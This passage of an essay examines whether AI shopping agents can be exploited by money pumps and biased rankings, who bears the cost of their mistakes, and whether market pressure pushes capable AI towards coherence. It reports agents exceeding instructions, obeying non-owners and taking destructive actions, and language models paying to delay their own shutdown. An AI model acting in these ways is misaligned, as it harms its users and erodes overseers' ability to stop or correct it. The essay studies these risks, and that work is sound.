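Copies of one model also share its flaws. Affonso (2026) argues in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that this makes AI agents far easier to exploit than people, because a trick that works on one person often fails on the next. Suppose a seller must spend $1,000 to find a sentence that gets some shoppers to pay $2 more. If 10,000 people visit his page and the sentence works on 3% of them, he earns an extra $600 and loses $400 overall. If half the visitors are copies of one agent and the sentence works on all of those copies, he earns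 at least an extra $10,000. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many use it to choose what to buy.

Different models have different flaws, though. The cheerful sentence about returns that swayed GPT-4o had no effect on Llama 3.3. A seller may not know which model is reading his page or how the customer worded the task, and the wording can also change the result. He doesn't know the customer's preferences either, unless her agent reveals them, as the buyer agents did in Alavi and Nozari's experiment.

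### How much an agent can lose

To run a money pump on an agent, someone has to get it to make many payments. With OpenAI's wallet, the user reviews the item and the total, picks a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Two programs could finish the thousand rounds of swaps in the opening example while their owners slept, but not if one of the owners had to approve 3,000 payments this way.

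Other limits apply even when nobody is supervising the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that an agent would fail if it tried to exceed its user's credit limit, and that most websites would ask it for a login and a means of payment. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends giving an agent its own bank account with a small balance.

If that account receives $500 a month, the user can't lose more than that. If the agent spends it all and wastes a tenth, she loses $600 a year, which wouldn't ruin her but is more than the £200 a year that British insurers' loyal customers were losing.

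A limit that the bank enforces is safer than one in the agent's instructions. Alavi and Nozari cite a 2025 study in which agents that negotiated for consumers overspent and agreed to unreasonable deals.

Approval of every purchase may not last either. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that an agent that needs approval for each purchase is only a faster checkout button, and that people should approve the instruction instead. Once they do, a money pump can work without a person approving each purchase.

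### Whether anyone notices

People in the money-pump experiments learned quickly because they could see themselves losing money. Someone who approves an agent's purchase sees the product and its price, but not the products the agent rejected. If her headphones work, she may never learn that an equally good pair cost $13 less. The employees in bad health plans had the same problem.

The agent may not learn from the mistake either. A language model doesn't change as a result of a conversation, and unless the software around it saves notes, it starts each task with no memory of the last. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) expects that agents may store memories of past interactions to improve over time. Even then, an agent may repeat a mistake, as Anthropic's shopkeeping model did with its discounts.

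Even a user who suspects that an agent made a mistake may struggle to prove it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how well online shops can deal with AI agents, found that the agent's record may be the only record of the terms on the page. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The shop has a valid order and the payment service has a valid charge, but only the AI company has a record of the instruction.

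A developer with records of millions of purchases could see that its agent picks the first product too often, which no single customer could, and one update would correct every copy. People have to learn one at a time, and they can forget.

A developer can also check an agent's choices before the agent buys anything. The software could show the model the same products in two different orders and, if its choice changes, ask the user to decide. Simple checks like this might work, since GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts of share prices were consistent with each other when it saw all the questions at once, though shopping may be different.

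### When rivals can't help

Competition between sellers protects only customers who compare offers. The agents in Microsoft's simulated marketplace often took the first offer they received, so a cheaper seller that answered second had little chance of a sale. Some retailers also ban AI agents from their sites, which leaves agents with fewer sellers to compare. But an agent that does compare offers can check many more shops than a person has time for, and the CMA thinks this could lower prices.

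Affonso's paper examines a harder problem, in which the company that runs the shopping site also profits from the agent's biases.

#### The model

Affonso simulated a site with six sellers and one AI agent that shops for every customer. With the model's amounts multiplied by 100 and read as dollars, the best product is worth $90 to a customer and costs $49, a gain of $41. The worst is worth $20 and costs $32, a loss of $12.

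The agent scores each product and is more likely to buy one with a higher score. Quality raises the score and price lowers it, but their combined effect gives the best product a score only about 0.05 higher than the worst. A place in the top three adds 0.90, first place adds another 0.40, and a badge such as "Top Pick" adds 1.20. If the site listed the worst product first and the best one last, with no badges, the agent would buy the worst about three times as often as the best.

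The site hands out the badges and decides how much its ranking depends on quality versus what sellers pay for a high position. Sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to embellish their descriptions. The site and the sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating, by repeating whatever has earned them the most. The agent stays the same throughout.

| Who learns | Customer's average gain per purchase | Change |
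|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the site ranks by quality | $30.30 | |
| Only the sellers | $33.30 | up 10% |
| Only the site | $22.20 | down 27% |
| The site and the sellers | $19.10 | down 37% |

Sellers who learn on their own help customers. The seller of the best product earns $34 on each sale and the seller of the worst earns $27, so sellers of better products can afford to put more into their descriptions. Because the agent is swayed by good descriptions, this steers it towards good products. The sellers' learning still helped customers when payments counted for two thirds of the ranking. When the ranking depended on payments alone, sellers of poor products could buy the top positions, and the sellers' learning cut customers' gains by 69%.

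Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion. It is vertical because the site and the sellers are at different levels of the market, and tacit because they never agree to anything. Competition law would have difficulty with this because it looks for some form of coordination between firms. The sellers mostly don't benefit, because they spend their profits on positions.

The harm fell to 15% when customers overrode half of the agent's choices. It was 20% on a site with 36 sellers, so adding sellers didn't remove it. When Affonso replaced the agent with one that looked only at quality and price, the extra harm from the site and the sellers learning together fell by 96%. This is some evidence that updating the agent could solve the problem.

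#### How far to trust the estimates

No real AI model made a choice in these simulations. Affonso took the sizes of the biases from tests of older AI models, such as one in which Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of the page 77% of the time. Prices follow a formula, so sellers can't win customers by cutting them, and the simulations leave out the price competition that protected Laibson's three-day consumer. Customers also can't leave for a more honest site, and the developer never improves the agent.

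The 37% also depends on Affonso's choice of baseline. The agent gives so little weight to quality and price that it does well only when the site puts good products at the top. With the bonuses removed and the other weights unchanged, it would choose almost at random, and customers would gain about $14 per purchase, less than the $19 they gain when the site and the sellers exploit the agent. So the 37% mainly measures what happens when an agent that follows rankings uses a site that has stopped ranking by quality. Tripling the agent's weight on quality roughly halved the extra harm from the site and sellers learning together.

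An agent that lets the order of the products decide its choice can look incoherent when it is acting on an outdated belief. It may trust the top of the list because good products used to be there, and a coherent shopper could make the same mistake.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing?

For now, the user usually pays for an agent's mistakes. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for their agents' transactions and require them to set limits, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, OpenAI's terms also cap what the company owes a user at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is more. Kiplinger compares an agent to someone who has borrowed the user's credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorized.

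Cardholders can still dispute a purchase that never arrives, but there is a gap in protection when a purchase goes through correctly and isn't what the user wanted. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and every company delivers what the agent ordered. The loss could fall on the user, the AI company, the seller, the site that ranked the options or the payment company, and Wagman says no rule decides which of them bears it. An American Express executive made much the same point to Digital Commerce 360 (2026) in April.

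That month American Express promised to cover such errors itself, and in November Kiplinger called it the only card company to do so. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets narrow conditions. The agent must be registered with the company and must have sent it a record of the customer's request, and the purchase must differ from that record. Claims may fail if the request was subjective, such as for the "best" product. So a customer who asked for the best headphones under $150 would probably get nothing back if her agent paid $13 too much because of a cheerful sentence. Most losses that researchers have traced to agents' inconsistency are of this kind.

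Small losses are also hard to recover in court. ConductAtlas reports that every payment platform it tracks in this market makes customers settle disputes individually and bars them from suing as a group. Few people would start a case over $2, even if a million others had lost $2 in the same way.

Consumer law is clearer about sellers' agents than about shoppers' agents. Under the CMA's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a British business is as responsible for its AI agents as for its employees, and can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover if they break consumer law. The CMA also thinks an agent that steers consumers against their economic interests is likely to break the law. This might cover a shopping agent that favours sellers who pay the AI company behind it, but probably not an honest agent that overpays.

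Legislators have not settled the question. A bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would make certain agents keep real-time records of what they do for users. At a conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI companies should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

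In Europe, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that month, with nearly twenty new duties (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the act would protect people who use AI agents. In 2025, the European Law Institute's members adopted the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which deal with such assistants directly but are not binding law.

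### What being driven out means for an agent

Unlike the traders in Blume and Easley's model, a shopping agent spends someone else's money, and its user can refill the account from her salary. The agent can't go bankrupt, and under American law nobody can hold it responsible for its mistakes (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026). An incoherent agent therefore disappears only if users abandon it or its developer replaces it.

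Users may have good reasons to keep an inconsistent agent that overpays. Suppose one agent saves a woman an hour of shopping a month but overpays by $10, while a more consistent rival never overpays but saves her only half an hour. If she values an hour at $30, the first agent is worth $20 a month to her and the second is worth $15, so she should keep the first even if she knows it overpays.

A developer can remove an agent much faster than a market can drive out a human trader, because it can retire every copy of a model in a day without waiting for anyone to lose their savings. But it may retire a model for being slow or expensive to run, and keep an inconsistent one that people like. A developer might even gain from an agent's mistakes. OpenAI takes no share of purchases made with its wallet, but Wagman warns that a company that earned fees or advertising money from sellers would have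 a conflict of interest that its users couldn't see.

Making AI companies liable for their agents' mistakes could give them a strong reason to find and fix those mistakes. Wagman cites the introduction of chips in payment cards as a precedent. The card industry made whichever party had not adopted the chip pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud, which gave everyone a strong reason to upgrade. Liability would work best for mistakes that a user can prove, such as booking the wrong weekend, and would do little about a price that was 10% too high.

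A business that lets agents trade or buy supplies with its own money bears their losses directly. If its agents keep overpaying, its costs rise, and the evidence about badly run firms applies to it almost unchanged.

### The case for transfer, and the case against

The best reason to expect agents to fare as people have is that many of the things that protected people did not depend on how people think, and agents use the same shops, cards and contracts. Competition between sellers can protect a customer who never understands her mistake, and a late fee has the same maximum whether a person or an agent forgets the payment.

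AI agents may avoid the mistakes that cost people the most. People forget about their subscriptions, but a program can check all of them every month. The CMA expects agents to flag unused subscriptions and to warn people before a price goes up. If they do, the evidence from people would overstate how much agents lose to hidden charges.

The best reason to doubt that the evidence from people carries over to AI agents is that some of the protections people had are weaker for agents. Copies of an agent vary much less than people do, and anyone can rehearse a trick on an agent in private, which is difficult with a person. People also noticed their losses, whereas an agent's user sees little of what it turned down. No money pumps against agents are known, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, because so few agents have been free to spend money without approval.

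The comparison with people seems soundest for an agent that makes small purchases with its user's approval. Such an agent is more likely to cost its user small sums for years than to ruin her. The comparison is weakest for agents that trade with other programs all day, with large budgets and nobody checking, because no group of human customers has been in that position.

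## Does the evidence support the claim that capable AI will be pushed towards coherence?

Few AI agents trade all day without supervision, but such agents are close to what Omohundro and Yudkowsky had in mind when they predicted that capable AI would be coherent.

In his talk, Omohundro argued that an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility can be exploited, losing resources without gaining anything it values. Other agents have an incentive to find its irrationalities and take its money, so economic life pushes it towards rational behaviour. But he added that competitors put pressure only on faults they are already exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI would look for all its own faults and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, calls such tendencies drives because they will be present unless someone explicitly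 counteracts them. On his account, markets are the weaker of two forces, and evidence about markets tests only that force.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a money pump for people who break the independence axiom. A switch starts at A before a coin toss. On heads, the player gets nothing. On tails, she gets $1 million for certain if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, her choice is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. Like most people, she prefers the second, so she pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she prefers the certain million, as most people also do, and pays another cent to move the switch back. Compared with leaving the switch alone, she loses one cent on heads and two cents on tails.

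*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the boldest version of the prediction. It concedes that perfect coherence takes too much computation for any real machine. But it argues that if people can easily predict that an AI will waste money in some way, a process powerful enough to build a very capable AI should find the same mistake and remove it. People would therefore be unable to predict any large inconsistency in such a system.

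Critics have divided this reasoning into three premises:

- Exploitability: a series of trades can lead anyone who breaks an axiom to a sure loss.
- Avoidance: advanced AI will not be open to such trades.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps to predict what it will do.

The exploitability premise fails for at least one axiom, since Gustafsson found no money pump against people who violate continuity. The informativeness premise holds only if we know something about what the AI wants, because any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function. Evidence from markets can test only the avoidance premise.

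### What would an AI gain by avoiding money pumps?

The argument that AI will avoid being exploitable is that developers will put enormous effort into making AI capable, keep the systems that work best, and use AI to improve them further. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this effort should make systems less exploitable. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the expected-utility theorem alone does not imply that an AI will be driven to become rational.

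The gain from coherence may also be small, because an incoherent AI loses nothing to a money pump unless somebody runs it. To do that, a dealer has to know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods. If an AI has circular preferences about three rare minerals, only somebody with a supply of those minerals can take advantage.

A dealer can also take money from a perfectly coherent AI through fraud, threats, hard bargaining or better information. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week experiment in which twenty researchers interacted with AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands on a computer. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions and were vulnerable to people who faked their identity. An agent with consistent preferences could fail in the same ways.

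This makes coherence less valuable but not worthless, because a dealer who can't deceive an agent may still be able to money-pump it. A pump also has an advantage over fraud for the dealer, since the victim agrees to every trade without being lied to.

#### Boards that can vote in circles

Companies face strong pressure to decide well, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Those who argue against avoiding such preferences take this as a sign that the danger is minor or that the benefits of majority voting outweigh it.

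In principle, an incoherent chooser can be exploited. The board in the opening section prefers plan A to B, B to C and C to A. A chairman who wants C can first hold a vote between A and B, which A wins, and then one between A and C, which C wins. If he wants A, he can start with B against C. He can get any of the three plans by choosing the order of the votes, without breaking any voting rule.

But he can't easily make the board pay to go round the cycle repeatedly, because boards don't normally reopen a decision an hour after making it. That habit limits the damage without making anyone's preferences consistent. The example is only suggestive, because it shows that a voting method that can produce cycles has survived, but not how often boards have cycles or what they lose from them.

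### What would coherence cost?

Engineers might save an AI more money by spending a month improving its knowledge of finance than by spending that month removing its inconsistencies. Checking for inconsistencies also takes computation. Thirty yes-or-no events can combine in more than a billion ways, and in the worst case an AI would have to consider a great many of these combinations to check that its probabilities are consistent.

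An AI may not want a more coherent successor either. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that ranks A first, B second and C third. The successor will pay to swap C for A. The first AI prefers C to A, so it would consider that money wasted.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that agents with limited time and computing power often have to choose between being coherent and being right. One of his examples is a buyer comparing three cars with automatic transmission:

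| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car is consistent, but she ends up with the one-star car. A better rule is to ignore price differences under $1,000 and compare safety instead. A buyer who follows this rule prefers A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first car is safer and costs less than $1,000 more. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she prefers C to A, and her preferences are circular.

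Thorstad also argues that agents benefit from having many rules of thumb and using whichever suits the problem. Each new rule makes good decisions more likely, but also makes the agent more likely to treat two similar problems differently.

This objection is stronger for people than for computers, at least in small problems. A program could value each safety star at $500 and add up the totals, which would be consistent and sensible. But nobody can list every feature and price that matters to a large business, so an AI that runs one will probably need shortcuts too.

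### Could AI make exploitation more common?

Defenders of avoidance can reply that the market evidence comes from weak exploiters, who couldn't practise on a copy of their victim. An AI's developer can test a copy first, though, so easier access to copies also makes inconsistencies easier to find and fix.

A better reply is that the stakes can be higher. Saving one customer $10 a year would not justify retraining a shopping agent. But if an AI handles $1 billion of purchases a year for a company and wastes 0.1% of that on inconsistent choices, the company loses $1 million a year, enough to pay several engineers to investigate.

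Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the more modest claim that incoherence creates an incentive to change. The agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or coherent agents may outcompete it. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what she could have had for $5.

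If the program wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, even though an outsider could describe what it did as exactly what it wanted. Grace doesn't know how strong such pressures are. She notes that people still make the inconsistent choices in the switch example, even though evolution has had hundreds of thousands of years to correct them. An incentive to change also doesn't guarantee a change. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, there may be no pressure at all on systems that have no preferences for their choices to work against.

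### Which version of the claim survives?

#### The strong claim

The evidence from markets doesn't support the strong claim that exploitation and competition will remove incoherence, so that capable AI will satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Researchers have had to run money pumps themselves, because they haven't found clear cases in ordinary markets. Competition between dealers can make circular trades free. Supermarkets have kept making costly pricing mistakes for years. In the rain-ticket market, inconsistent Frank drove out coherent Bob because Frank's bets were closer to the truth.

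Evidence from AI models doesn't support the strong claim either. The most coherent forecaster in Andrews and Sarkar's test wasn't the most capable model, and the choices studied in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* didn't fit any single ranking.

#### The moderate claim

The moderate claim, that capable AI will lose the inconsistencies that cost it a noticeable amount, has better support. Most people in the money-pump experiments soon stopped reversing their preferences, and trading seems to have ended sports-card dealers' reluctance to swap.

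The moderate claim fails where nobody notices the loss, which may have been the case for the Chicago traders whose bets depended on how often they saw their results. Even when people notice the loss, as with late fees on credit cards, they can forget the lesson within months.

Whether AI is pushed towards coherence therefore depends on whether somebody who can change the system measures the losses from its incoherent choices. A company whose agents buy its supplies has a reason to measure them, while a shopper may never find out. Even where this pressure works, it may remove only the mistakes that have already cost somebody money. An AI could be very consistent about the prices it trades at every day and still contradict itself about rare or unfamiliar choices.

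#### The weak claim

None of the evidence contradicts Grace's view that incoherence creates some pressure towards coherence. But we can't predict from this view alone how coherent an AI will become or how soon.

AI models may also become coherent for reasons that have little to do with markets. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models were more consistent, although no one had been exploiting the smaller ones for money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers models' preferences from the scores they give to each possible answer. It finds that models respond to the economic content of a choice as textbook rational agents would, but that irrelevant features also change their answers. It adds that these failures are not fixed properties of the underlying model. Evidence like this supports the prediction that AI will be largely coherent, but not the argument that exploitation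 will make it so.

### Should a designer ever make an AI incoherent on purpose?

Some researchers want to design AI agents that violate the completeness axiom. An agent with incomplete preferences may have no preference between two options and still have none when one of them gets slightly better. For example, someone choosing between careers in law and music might remain undecided if the law career paid another $100 a year, whereas the raise would settle the choice if she had been exactly indifferent.

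*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that training often hides such gaps. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and don't let them say that the two can't be compared. A fully rational person can then look irrational, and the AI learns from choices that don't reflect what she thinks.

The best-developed proposal concerns switching AI off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent would still prefer making more money to making less within a given period, but it would have no preference between shutting down today and next year. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely it was to run for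 each length of time. It would therefore have no reason to pay to delay its own shutdown.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way, using simple computer games and two language models. They then tested the language models in a situation unlike their training, where the models could pay to influence when they would shut down. The average probability that they would pay fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of questions on which paying was their most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

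#### The pump against incomplete preferences

Suppose an agent owns A and has no preference between A and B, or between B and a version of A that is worth a dollar less. A dealer offers B for A, and the agent may accept. The dealer then offers the worse version of A for B, and the agent may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

The agent can prevent this without complete preferences. It can remember that it once held A and refuse any trade that would leave it with a worse version of A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out a more general rule, under which the agent compares whole plans instead of single trades and its preferences can't force it into a sure loss.

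The agent could still miss opportunities. An agent with incomplete preferences can be pictured as a two-member committee in which either member can veto any trade. If half the trades on offer would gain one member $10 and cost the other $1, and the rest would do the reverse, the members would veto every trade and gain nothing. If they agreed in advance to accept every trade, each would gain an average of $9 for every two trades.

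*Why Not Subagents?* argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make such agreements, or modify themselves to the same effect, until their preferences are complete. If so, the agent itself is a greater danger to Thornley's design than dealers are. Arbital similarly warns that anyone building a deliberately incoherent AI must deal with the changes the AI might make to itself or to other agents it creates.

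Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the design gives up too much even if nobody exploits it. In one of Cullen and colleagues' games, an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. Suppose it can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. An agent trained to have no preference between lengths presses it half the time and averages 50.5. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare its coins only with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

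Thorstad also questions whether a designer has to make an AI violate an axiom. His dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks. An AI could likewise prefer to go on working unless someone asks it to stop. Thornley's proof that agents will tend to interfere with a shutdown button assumes that they don't care about the interference itself, but an agent that respected people's requests might care about it.

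#### Guarding against particular trades

How much money an agent loses by departing from the axioms depends on who can choose the trades. If a user approves each purchase, or the agent deals only with a few known suppliers, others have little chance to exploit it. A simple guard will then usually take less work than making the agent coherent. For example, the agent could refuse any swap that would give it back something it had already owned and leave it with less money. With this rule, the woman in the opening example would lose two cents instead of $30.

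Such a rule must not interfere with ordinary choices. Grace points out that a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't been money-pumped, because she wanted to see Paris. The rule therefore suits goods that an agent buys only to trade. It also needs a record shared by every copy of the agent, because otherwise a dealer could make each swap with a different copy.

An agent that sets prices for anyone who wants to trade is at greater risk, because its customers choose the trades. It can still protect itself with a margin between its buying and selling prices. If its incoherence score on Andrews and Sarkar's measure is 1%, it can sell each $1 ticket for a cent more than its own estimate and buy for a cent less, and no set of bets on those events can guarantee it a loss. GPT-OSS-120B would typically need a fifth of a cent each way, while Mistral Small 3.2 would need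 20 cents, and few customers would trade at such prices.

A rival with more coherent forecasts could offer better prices than the Mistral model and take its business without ever running a Dutch book against it. The designer would then have to make the model's forecasts more coherent or stop setting prices. In a business like this, making the forecasts more coherent is likely to cost less than guarding against each trade, especially when the agent prices thousands of related events and nobody can foresee every combination of bets.
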